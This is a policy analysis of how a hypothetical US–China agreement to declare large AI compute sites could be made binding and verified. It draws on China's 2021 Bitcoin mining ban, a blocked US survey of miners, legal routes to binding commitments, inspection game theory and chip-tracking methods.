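The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge estimates each country's share of Bitcoin mining. China's share had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before the ban, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*. The June to August 2021 figures come from CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022), and the later Cambridge figures come from Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The last figure is from Hashrate Index, an industry data service, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025).

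| Date | China's share of Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| June 2021 | 34.3% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| October 2025 | 14% |

The Cambridge researchers rely on data from mining pools rather than observing the mines. Most miners join a pool, which combines their computing power and divides the rewards. The pool's operator can tell roughly where each miner's internet connection comes from. A few pools give Cambridge their totals by country, and the researchers assume that the rest of the world's miners are distributed in the same way.

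This method has two weaknesses. First, the sample is small. In 2020 it consisted of three Chinese pools with about 30% of the world's mining power, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded*. Cambridge later added Foundry, an American pool, but one of the four stopped reporting in November 2021. Second, miners can disguise their location by routing their connections through another country. In the Cambridge data, Germany had 3% of the world's mining power and Ireland had 2%, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

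The researchers doubted that so much mining could have returned to China in a single month. They thought it more likely that many Chinese miners had never left, but had used foreign connections to hide in July and August and felt safe enough to use Chinese ones by September.

The Cambridge figures support this explanation. Miners measure their computing power by hashrate, the number of guesses per second, and one EH/s is 10^18 guesses. The American figures for August imply a world total of about 121 EH/s, none of it in China. The Chinese figures for September imply a total of about 137 EH/s, with 30 in China and 106 elsewhere. If the recorded locations were right, mining outside China shrank by 14 EH/s in a month when the industry was growing. More probably, at least that much mining in China had previously been recorded as being in other countries.

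Many Chinese machines did stop, however. Anyone can estimate the world's total hashrate from Bitcoin's public records, without knowing where the miners are. The total fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share before the crackdown, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Geographic shift*. Some of the machines then went abroad. By August, Kazakhstan had 18% of the world's mining, and the American share had risen to 35%, from 22% in June.

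China's share also understates the recovery, because the world total was rising. By January 2022, about seven months after the ban, covert miners in China had about 40 EH/s, almost as much as the 41 EH/s the whole Chinese industry had in June 2021, the month the authorities shut it down. Power cuts had already lowered the June figure, so the level before the ban was higher, and newer machines may account for part of the increase since then.

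According to Cambridge, the covert miners hid mainly by using off-grid electricity and spreading their machines over many small sites. The South China Morning Post reported that by 2025 some were taking advantage of the data centre boom in energy-rich provinces.

### The American survey

American officials wanted only information about mining. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity, according to Utility Dive. The EIA argued in a Federal Register notice that growing demand from miners and strained electricity systems could contribute to public harm in an unexpected event.

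A US federal agency that wants to send out a new questionnaire normally has to publish it, wait for public comments and then get approval from the White House budget office. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) used an emergency procedure that skips the comments. It applied on 24 January 2024 and had approval two days later. The survey, Form EIA-862, went to 82 cryptocurrency mining companies, which had to answer every month until July. EIA estimated that each monthly response would take half an hour.

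The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued on 22 February, the day before the first answers were due. They complained of "sloppy government process, contrived and self-inflicted urgency, and invasive government data collection", as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024). EIA offered not to penalise anyone for a month, but this didn't satisfy the judge. On 23 February, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024) stopped EIA from collecting the data or sharing what it already had.

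The judge gave two main reasons. EIA could skip the comments only if waiting for them was reasonably likely to cause public harm, and the facts it gave fell "far short" of showing that. The judge also rejected the estimate that the survey would take half an hour, since the plaintiffs had already spent more than 40 hours on it.

EIA withdrew the survey on 26 February, a month after its approval. In the *Notice of Agreement* (2024) that the two sides filed on 1 March, the government promised to destroy every answer it had received, publish a new proposal and allow 60 days for comments. It also paid the plaintiffs $2,199.45 towards their legal costs.

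The court never made a final ruling. Its order concerned EIA's use of the emergency approval process and did not bar the government from asking miners about their electricity use. The miners' main argument would not have worked against the survey that the Commerce Department's BIS sent to AI companies on the day EIA got its approval, because BIS was using a standing approval. A future compute survey would be safer from legal challenge if officials obtained a standing approval in advance.

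When EIA consulted the miners again later in 2024, some feared that the government might use the data against them. One researcher suggested having a university run the survey to win their trust. Lee Bratcher, the Texas Blockchain Council's president, asked why EIA had singled out miners and said that surveying data centres in general would have been better. EIA has since proposed a national survey that covers data centres more generally. If the survey goes ahead on schedule, EIA will have its first national figures at least three years after it tried to collect them from miners within a month.

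### What a rival could learn from each case

Beijing ordered a whole industry to close, while Washington ordered 82 companies to fill in a form. Because these orders weren't equally difficult, their results don't show that China is better at collecting information. The Shanghai pledges suggest that Chinese authorities lacked a reliable list of miners. They could shut down the mines they knew about very quickly, but were much less successful with the others.

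The American courts made the government's failure easy to follow from abroad. Anyone could read the judge's reasons, when the survey ended and the terms on which EIA could try again. If an American company refused to report its compute and won in court, Beijing would probably know within a day. It might well suspect that Washington had been glad to lose, but it would know that the American declaration had a gap.

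Enforcement failures are less visible in China. No miner won a public court case against the ban, and most covert miners had good reason to keep silent. Outsiders learned about them because Bitcoin's public data show how much mining takes place worldwide, and because mining pools shared data on location. AI has no equivalent data, so a company can train a model on 50,000 chips without leaving any public record from which outsiders could estimate the number.

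### AI data centres are harder to hide

Bitcoin mining machines can run almost anywhere with cheap electricity. They barely need to communicate with each other, so an owner can divide 10,000 of them among 50 sheds. The owner can also shut them down when electricity is expensive or an inspector is near, and restart them later with little loss. Large AI training clusters need thousands of chips with very fast links between them, usually in one place or a few neighbouring buildings. They also need heavy cooling, skilled technicians and a steady supply of replacement parts. According to Earthjustice's *Unsolved Mystery*, data centres typically run around the clock, and many are backed by large technology companies.

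Those companies have more to lose than a covert miner. A miner can sell coins without revealing where they came from, but a cloud company needs customers, lenders and chip suppliers who know that it exists. Large data centres also attract political attention. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has pledged a moratorium on them, according to KEDT. Less AI compute could therefore probably escape an order than China's experience with small mines suggests, at least at sites large enough for satellites to find.

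Smaller clusters are more like mines, because they fit in an ordinary server room. Owners can also misstate what a visible building contains, as they did with the mines that posed as data centres. An AI hall could likewise be passed off as an ordinary cloud facility, and inspectors would have to go inside to find out.

Local officials would also have more reason to protect AI data centres than they had to protect mining. Beijing thought mining wasted electricity and contributed little to the economy, yet a lot of it survived. The central government wants AI computing capacity, and provinces compete to attract it. If Beijing agreed to a ceiling, it would be asking local leaders to give up capacity it had spent years telling them to build.

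### Making an American promise binding

An agreement with China would bind the United States as a country, but American companies would have to obey it only if domestic law required them to. A president could try to bind both the country and its companies in several ways, which differ in how long they take and how easily a successor could reverse them.

A treaty, which needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, would show the strongest commitment, but it might still create no duty for companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, as it had to do for the chemical weapons treaty. A treaty also might not last, because the Constitution has no rule on who can end one, and presidents have withdrawn from several without a vote in Congress, including the ban on intermediate-range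 missiles.

An *executive agreement* takes effect when the president or an authorised official signs it. It could be ready within days of a summit, but it can't give companies new duties unless an existing law allows that. A successor could end it just as quickly. President Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which President Obama had never submitted to the Senate, less than three years after it was concluded. The AI channel opened at the Geneva talks in 2024 also did not continue after the change of administration, according to the Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026).

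A federal arms control law also restricts the president's freedom to act alone. It requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way. It isn't clear whether AI chips would count as armaments. A promise to report them would probably be outside this law, but a ceiling on them might not be.

A statute needs only a majority in each chamber, though opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 votes. Congress could approve an agreement with China and create the reporting duty in the same law. It approved a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union on long-range missiles by an ordinary joint resolution. Once the duty was law, a later president could not repeal it without Congress, but could enforce it weakly or cut the staff who checked the reports.

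Emergency and defence powers are the fastest way to make companies act. The Defense Production Act already allows compulsory surveys of industry, and the president can use emergency economic powers to regulate dealings with foreigners, such as renting chips to Chinese customers. These economic powers are harder to apply to purely domestic business, and an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Courts generally defer to presidents on national security more than the Texas judge deferred to EIA, but the miners' case shows that a weak claim of urgency can fail badly in court.

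| Route | Time until companies have to act | How a later president could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with a law to carry it out | 7 years for chemical plants, 11 for nuclear sites, counted from signature | Withdraw from the treaty, though the law would remain |
| Executive agreement alone | Days to sign, but no new duty for companies | End it immediately |
| Statute | Months to years | Only with Congress, apart from weak enforcement |
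| Defence or emergency powers | Under 3 months for the BIS survey | Revoke the order immediately |

The quickest routes are also the easiest to reverse. President Biden's order on AI reporting lasted less than 15 months before his successor revoked it. Washington could use the Defense Production Act for a first declaration and ask Congress for a permanent law while the two sides checked the results. Until the law passed, Beijing would have to assume that the American reports might stop after the next election, so it might hold back some of its own data, particularly facts it could never take back, such as suppliers' names.

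### Making a Chinese promise binding

China's leaders face fewer formal obstacles. The Communist Party's top leadership would decide whether to accept an agreement, and the national legislature would be very unlikely to refuse to ratify it. Ministries could then order companies to report. A company that objected could lobby officials privately, but it could not expect a judge to suspend a national campaign within a day, because Chinese courts and regulators answer to the party.

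The ministries might cause more delay than the legislature. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis lists eight bodies with an interest in advanced AI, including the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the economic planners, the foreign ministry and the armed forces. It argues that in both countries the people who understand AI models best often lack authority, while those with authority lack the expertise. The center expects the process to take at least one or two years and to produce a flexible set of arrangements rather than a single arms control treaty.

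That analysis concerns the testing of AI models, for which neither country has a settled lead agency. China is better organised for compute, since two agencies already run monitoring platforms. But they keep separate records, the foreign ministry would probably have a large role in the negotiations, and the armed forces would want their sites left out. If the agencies disagreed about what to disclose, a senior party leader might have to decide. Without such a leader's attention, an agreement could stall even if nobody openly opposed it.

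China's local governments often have different interests from Beijing's. During the campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, officials in some industrial provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local factories. Compliance improved after Beijing sent central inspection teams that bypassed local officials. Beijing could send similar teams to count chips, and their reports might be more reliable than the provinces' own. An American inspector would still want to visit some of the same sites, because the central teams would work for the government whose declaration was being checked.

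### Beijing's instructions on Nvidia chips

In a more recent case involving AI chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, its slowed-down chip for China. Officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In September, the regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. According to later reports, new data centres with state funding would have to use Chinese chips.

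The companies seem to have largely obeyed, at least in their open purchases. Nvidia told investors that it had sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with the billions it had earlier earned from the chip. But this doesn't prove that the instructions caused the fall. The United States had blocked H20 sales in April and began granting licences again only in August, and some customers may have preferred to wait for a faster chip.

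The instructions were also easy to enforce because Nvidia is a single, well-known seller, chips bought legally have to pass through Chinese customs, and the few large buyers depend on the government's goodwill. The instructions had less effect on other sources of chips. ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling in 2025 is large, though it doesn't separate the months before and after the instructions. Chinese companies also kept looking for Nvidia chips to rent abroad. As with the miners, demand appears to have moved to places where officials in Beijing had less control.

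Beijing did not publish the September instruction, so outsiders had to rely on unnamed sources to learn what it covered and whom it bound. If Beijing used the same method to carry out an agreement, American officials might not know exactly what it had told Chinese companies to report, or whether it had later told them by telephone to stop.

Chinese commitments are less vulnerable to elections than American ones, but they can still weaken when priorities change. China's ban on cryptocurrency mining has been official policy since 2021, yet in October 2025 the country was again the world's third-largest miner. A compute agreement could weaken in the same way if its terms stayed the same but fewer officials each year checked whether companies were complying.

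## A declaration deal between the two countries, worked through

Neither government has proposed a compute declaration, so the deal described here is hypothetical. The two countries would tell each other where their large AI sites are and how many chips they hold. Neither would promise to limit its compute or to say what the chips were doing. The terms would be:

1. Each government lists every site on its territory with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, giving the location, operator, power supply, and number and model of chips. A separate annex covers chips that its companies own or rent abroad.
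2. The governments exchange their lists simultaneously, in stages.
3. Inspectors count chips at the sites they visit.
4. Each side may make 20 visits a year.
5. Every three months, each government reports new chips, removed chips and new sites.
6. A joint commission handles disputes.

The threshold is about the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents usually needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is small, but the result fits the physical explanation. Chinese sites at the threshold would probably be easier to spot than American ones, because their less efficient chips need more power and cooling for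 the same computing capacity.

A site at the threshold could also do only limited training. At 40% of their rated FP16 speed, 10,000 H100s would take almost ten months to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Commerce Department in 2024 wanted companies to report their training plans.

### How much a 10% omission would hide

At the end of 2025, the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the compute tracked by Epoch AI, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. Chinese owners had 1.12 million, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for smuggled chips, which brings the Chinese total to about 1.8 million. ChinaTalk's total of about 2.8 million also includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries.

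These figures are now a year old. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity of newly sold chips was doubling every nine months. If the hyperscalers' stock grew at that rate, it reached about 28 million by the end of September. China's official total for the same date equals about 2.6 million H100s.

| | American hyperscalers | China, at home |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 14 million | 1.8 million |
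| 10% omission | 1.4 million | 0.18 million |
| Omission as a share of the other side's stock | 78% | 1.3% |
| Rough stock in September 2026 | 28 million | 2.6 million |
| 10% omission | 2.8 million | 0.26 million |

The American column leaves out other American owners, such as CoreWeave, but includes chips that the hyperscalers keep abroad. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the chips abroad. If they were 20% of the 2025 stock, 2.8 million H100-equivalents would belong in the American annex rather than the main list. That is more than China's whole stock then, so an agreement without the annex would have a very large gap.

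If both countries were allowed a 10% margin of error, the United States could hide almost eight times as much compute as China. That difference would matter most if the deal was meant to compare the two countries' strength. If it was meant to detect a dangerous training project, the Chinese omission would be serious too, because 180,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days.

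The negotiators could instead set a fixed margin, such as 50,000 H100-equivalents. The United States would then have to account for its 2025 stock to within 0.4%, and China to within 2.8%. This would be much harder for the United States, but a fixed margin is better for detecting a dangerous project, because the same number of chips can do the same work in either country.

### The list and the exchange

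The United States would find it harder than China to produce the baseline list, because it has no register and even a compulsory survey would probably take about four months. Beijing could start with the 52 facilities that the industry ministry counted in June 2026 as having more than 10,000 AI chips each. It would still have to convert the chips to H100-equivalents, because 10,000 of Huawei's 910C chips come to only about 7,700, while a site with 4,000 of Nvidia's B200s would reach the threshold. Beijing would also want an amnesty before it listed smuggled chips.

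China would find the exchange harder, because its list would probably contain more new information. The governments could limit the risk by exchanging totals first, then locations and finally chip models. If one side stopped after the totals, the other would have revealed little.

Each government could also hand over an encrypted copy of its full list at the start and release the keys in stages. Neither could then rewrite its later entries after seeing the other's earlier ones. The encryption would not show that either list was complete, and the US government would still need legal authority to send companies' data to China.

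### Counting chips and choosing sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections could start immediately if governments granted access. Inspectors would count the chips at a site and install cameras to check that none were removed.

Inspectors wouldn't need to open every cabinet. Suppose a site claims that some of its cabinets hold only ordinary servers, but 5% of those cabinets contain AI chips. If inspectors opened 60 of them at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one with AI chips. They would have to choose the cabinets themselves, without warning the operator.

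China would probably find chip counts harder to accept, because the chips' model and serial numbers could expose its suppliers. American inspectors might also find a chip that isn't sold outside China and have to rely on its maker's rating or ask for a speed test. American companies would worry more about customers' data and the layout of their networks, which inspectors could see while counting chips.

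The number of visits matters as much as what happens during them. Suppose the American list has 300 sites and the Chinese list has 60, and a tenth of the entries on each are false. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a false entry, their chances of finding at least one are:

| Rule | Visits in the US | China's chance of finding a false entry | Visits in China | US chance of finding a false entry |
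|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 visits each | 20 | 89% | 20 | 92% |
| 10% of sites each | 30 | 96% | 6 | 48% |

Equal numbers of visits give the two sides similar chances of detection, while visiting equal percentages of their sites strongly favours China. But with 20 visits each, inspectors would visit a Chinese site every three years on average and an American site every 15. The visits would burden China more, although the United States would have more trouble guaranteeing each one because a company could insist on a warrant.

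### New chips and disputes

The baseline list would soon be out of date. If the American stock doubles every nine months, it grows by about 26% a quarter, and a three-month-old list leaves out about a fifth of the chips. China's official total rose by 19% in the third quarter of 2026, so a Chinese list of the same age would leave out about 16%. Even an honest list could therefore leave out a larger share than the 10% omission considered above.

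The United States would find it harder to keep up. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in that quarter, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Until recently, outsiders could assume that Google owned all TPUs, but according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Broadcom plans to sell them to other companies too, including Anthropic. Nvidia often sells through server makers, so officials might have to collect records from several companies to trace one chip to its owner.

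China would find it harder than the United States to prove that its reports were complete. Most of the advanced chips that American companies buy depend on TSMC in Taiwan and three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese inspectors could compare American reports with those suppliers' records, if the suppliers and the authorities in Taiwan and South Korea agreed. American inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories and would still miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in indictments and investigative reporting, which is less than half of its median estimate of the total smuggled.

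Disputes would often begin with a building that one side had seen from above and the other hadn't declared. The owner's government might have two weeks to explain it, and the commission could then arrange a visit within a month. Many suspicions would be false. For example, a cryptocurrency mine could look like an AI data centre because its demand for power is steady. The Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such mines in the United States, some using up to 500 megawatts.

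Washington might be unable to arrange a visit on time if the owner went to court. Beijing could probably let inspectors into the building within days but would find it harder to dispel the suspicion. An American company's accounts, permits and suppliers could help confirm an innocent explanation. In China, American inspectors would have fewer independent records and might wonder whether the owner had moved the chips before the visit.

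### When inspection makes a deal possible

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a model that helps explain why two countries might reject a deal that would benefit both. In the basic version, one state could secretly build weapons and the other wants to stop it. Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but may also reveal other secrets that would help the inspecting state in a conflict. The deal therefore has to allow enough inspection to detect cheating without revealing so much that the inspected state is better off refusing.

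Under the transparency condition, a cheat must expect to lose more than it gains. Leaving out the model's adjustment for future payoffs, this condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that doesn't succeed. S is what the cheating country would lose if the deal ended, G is what it would gain from success, and k is the cost of the attempt. The deal ends whether the attempt succeeds or is detected, because the model assumes that a country that cheats successfully will reveal its new strength to use it in bargaining.

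Under the security condition, the inspecting state must gain more from keeping the deal than from using what it learns to attack, build more weapons or impose sanctions. The inspected state will therefore refuse inspections that make betrayal too attractive. This fits China's fear that Washington would use a declaration to choose targets for sanctions.

In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both sides build weapons and inspect each other. Each side then needs a large enough share of the deal's benefits to keep it from cheating or exploiting the other's openness. If inspections are too dangerous for either side, there may be no deal.

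The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the deal is worth 10 points, and a side that cheats has a 20% chance of succeeding and expects to gain 2.4 points after costs. If the chance of detection is 50%, a side that cheats has a 60% chance of losing the deal, so each side needs to get at least 4 points from the deal to stay honest. China has more to fear from inspection, because the United States could gain more from what it learned.

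| Inspection | Chance of detection | Points each side needs to stay honest | US gain from exploiting what it learns | Chinese gain from exploiting what it learns | Total points needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10% | 8.6 | 0 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Moderate | 50% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Intrusive | 90% | 2.6 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Each side must get enough points from the deal to keep it honest and at least as many as it could gain by exploiting the other. Only moderate inspection meets both sides' needs with the 10 points available. Light inspection needs more than 10 because it catches too few cheats. Intrusive inspection would need 12, with 9 for the United States to keep it from exploiting China's openness and 3 for China. If the United States could gain only 3 points from what its inspectors learned, the total would fall to 6 and intrusive inspection would work.

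The history that Coe and Vaynman examine fits the model fairly well. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because civilian factories could switch to military production. Britain opposed inspections that might reveal how few military supplies it had. Large data centres are more like the warships, and the use of the chips inside them is more like the aircraft factories, so a declaration of sites is more realistic than a declaration of use.

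If Beijing refused a visit, the refusal alone wouldn't show whether it was hiding chips or protecting a supplier. In Iraq in the 1990s, for example, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service, and American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow him.

The model treats each country as a single decision-maker, so it can't represent an American company that refuses an inspection its government has promised. It also assumes that inspectors never mistake honest behaviour for cheating, though Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain. Disputes over compute would produce many false alarms, so the commission should ask for an explanation before either side can impose a penalty.

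### Three claims about bargaining strength

In the model, a state's bargaining strength depends on how well it would do without a deal. The United States has far more compute and can keep building without one. Central control would strengthen China's position if it allowed faster building, but China's main limit is its supply of advanced chips, which orders from Beijing can't quickly increase. Control would be more useful for carrying out the agreement quickly, because Beijing can order companies to report, while Washington may have to fight them in court. It could also make China's mistakes look worse, because Washington would be less likely to believe that an omission was an accident.

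Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty caused by a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible. An American election might therefore create an opportunity for a deal as well as threaten an existing one.

The claim that openness makes American statements more believable is stronger. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside, which reduces the need for inspections. Chinese analysts could check much of an American site list against permits, accounts and satellite images, but the list could still omit a lot. Epoch AI could not attribute 3.36 million of the world's H100-equivalents to a large known owner or to China. If even a third of those were in the United States, the uncertain part of the American total would equal more than half of all the compute in China.

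It's less clear that the side with less to reveal bargains better. The United States has fewer secret sites, so American inspectors would probably learn more than Chinese ones. In the example, the United States could therefore demand 9 of the 10 points under intrusive inspection, but China would refuse those terms and there would be no deal. Under moderate inspection, 2 points are left over after both sides' minimum needs are met, and the model doesn't predict who would get them. China may have less to reveal in another sense, because it has fewer chips, but the value of its secrets matters more than their number.

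### Checks that need little trust

Physical counts depend less than most other checks on trust in either political system, because inspectors see the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks on how the chips are used, so that a cheater would have to defeat several. The table groups some of these layers together, and its last column is inferred from the weaknesses the paper describes.

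| Check | Readiness | Need for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Physical counts and cameras | Possible now, with access | Low |
| Security features inside chips | Some exist, but older chips may need replacing | High if the other side made the chips |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Need more development and testing | Low if both sides examine the devices |
| Power meters and other sensors, with repeats of sample work | Technical problems remain | Low if both sides secure the equipment |
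| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Possible with little preparation | High, because staff must be able to speak safely |
| National intelligence | In use | Low for the state that collects it, high for others |

Chips can also help confirm their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a chip exchanges signals with servers around the world, and the response times show roughly where it is. The method keeps the exact address private, but a cheat who extracted the chip's secret digital key could fake its location.

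Another device would sit beside an AI chip and check its work without revealing customers' data or the AI model. Its casing could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed designing and manufacturing suitable devices among the unsolved problems.

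The hypothetical deal could start without such devices because it doesn't cover use. That would also avoid a problem raised in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which is that governments may want to restrain military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. The two governments could test the devices at a few volunteer sites before deciding whether to extend the deal.

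None of the equipment would help much at an undeclared site, because nobody would have installed it there. Three independent checks, each with a 50% chance of catching a violation, have an 88% chance together, but only 50% if just one of them works at the site. Catching violations at undeclared sites would depend mostly on intelligence, whistleblowers and chip sales records.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. A site with about 1,000 has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. A cheat could split 180,000 H100-equivalents among 36 sites of 5,000 each, keeping each one below the threshold.

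Such small sites used to be a poor substitute for one large cluster, but Scher and Thiergart expect better methods of training across many sites to make them more useful. They therefore recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Tracking would probably work better than lowering the site threshold for chips made after the deal began, but it wouldn't find older chips that had already disappeared from the records.

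### Identical duties or unlike concessions

The hypothetical deal imposes nearly identical duties on the two countries, so each could compare the other's reports with its own, and neither would have to decide how many site visits an export licence was worth. American senators would also find equal duties easier to defend. But Beijing already rejects identical transparency for nuclear weapons, and it would probably object that the same compute declaration would be a greater burden on China.

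The two governments could instead exchange different concessions, so that each receives something it values more than a matching one. China might open its chip factories and declare its smuggled chips. In return, the United States might limit its use of the information for sanctions, permit some chip sales and report its companies' overseas sites in more detail.

The two countries wouldn't need to agree on the purpose of the deal. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as separate aims, and finds that policymakers have often pursued several at once. He argues that the Nixon administration did so in negotiating the 1972 treaty on missile defences. In a compute deal, the United States might want to know more about Chinese chip production, while China might want more predictable access to chips.

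The inspections could also be unequal. In the numerical example, moderate inspection in China with intrusive inspection in the United States requires only 7 of the 10 points. That is less than moderate inspection in both countries, because China has more to lose from intrusive visits. But China would have a 90% chance of detecting American cheating, while the United States would have only a 50% chance of detecting Chinese cheating. An American president would struggle to win support for those terms without a large Chinese concession elsewhere.

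When the two sides make different kinds of concessions, the deal is also harder to reverse fairly. If it failed, Washington could cancel an export licence, but American officials would still know any supplier's name that Beijing had disclosed. The governments could reduce this risk by using identical rules for sites and chip counts, then trading the more sensitive concessions in small steps. Beijing might give access to one chip factory in return for licences for a fixed number of chips, and withhold suppliers' names until Congress had passed a law to protect them.
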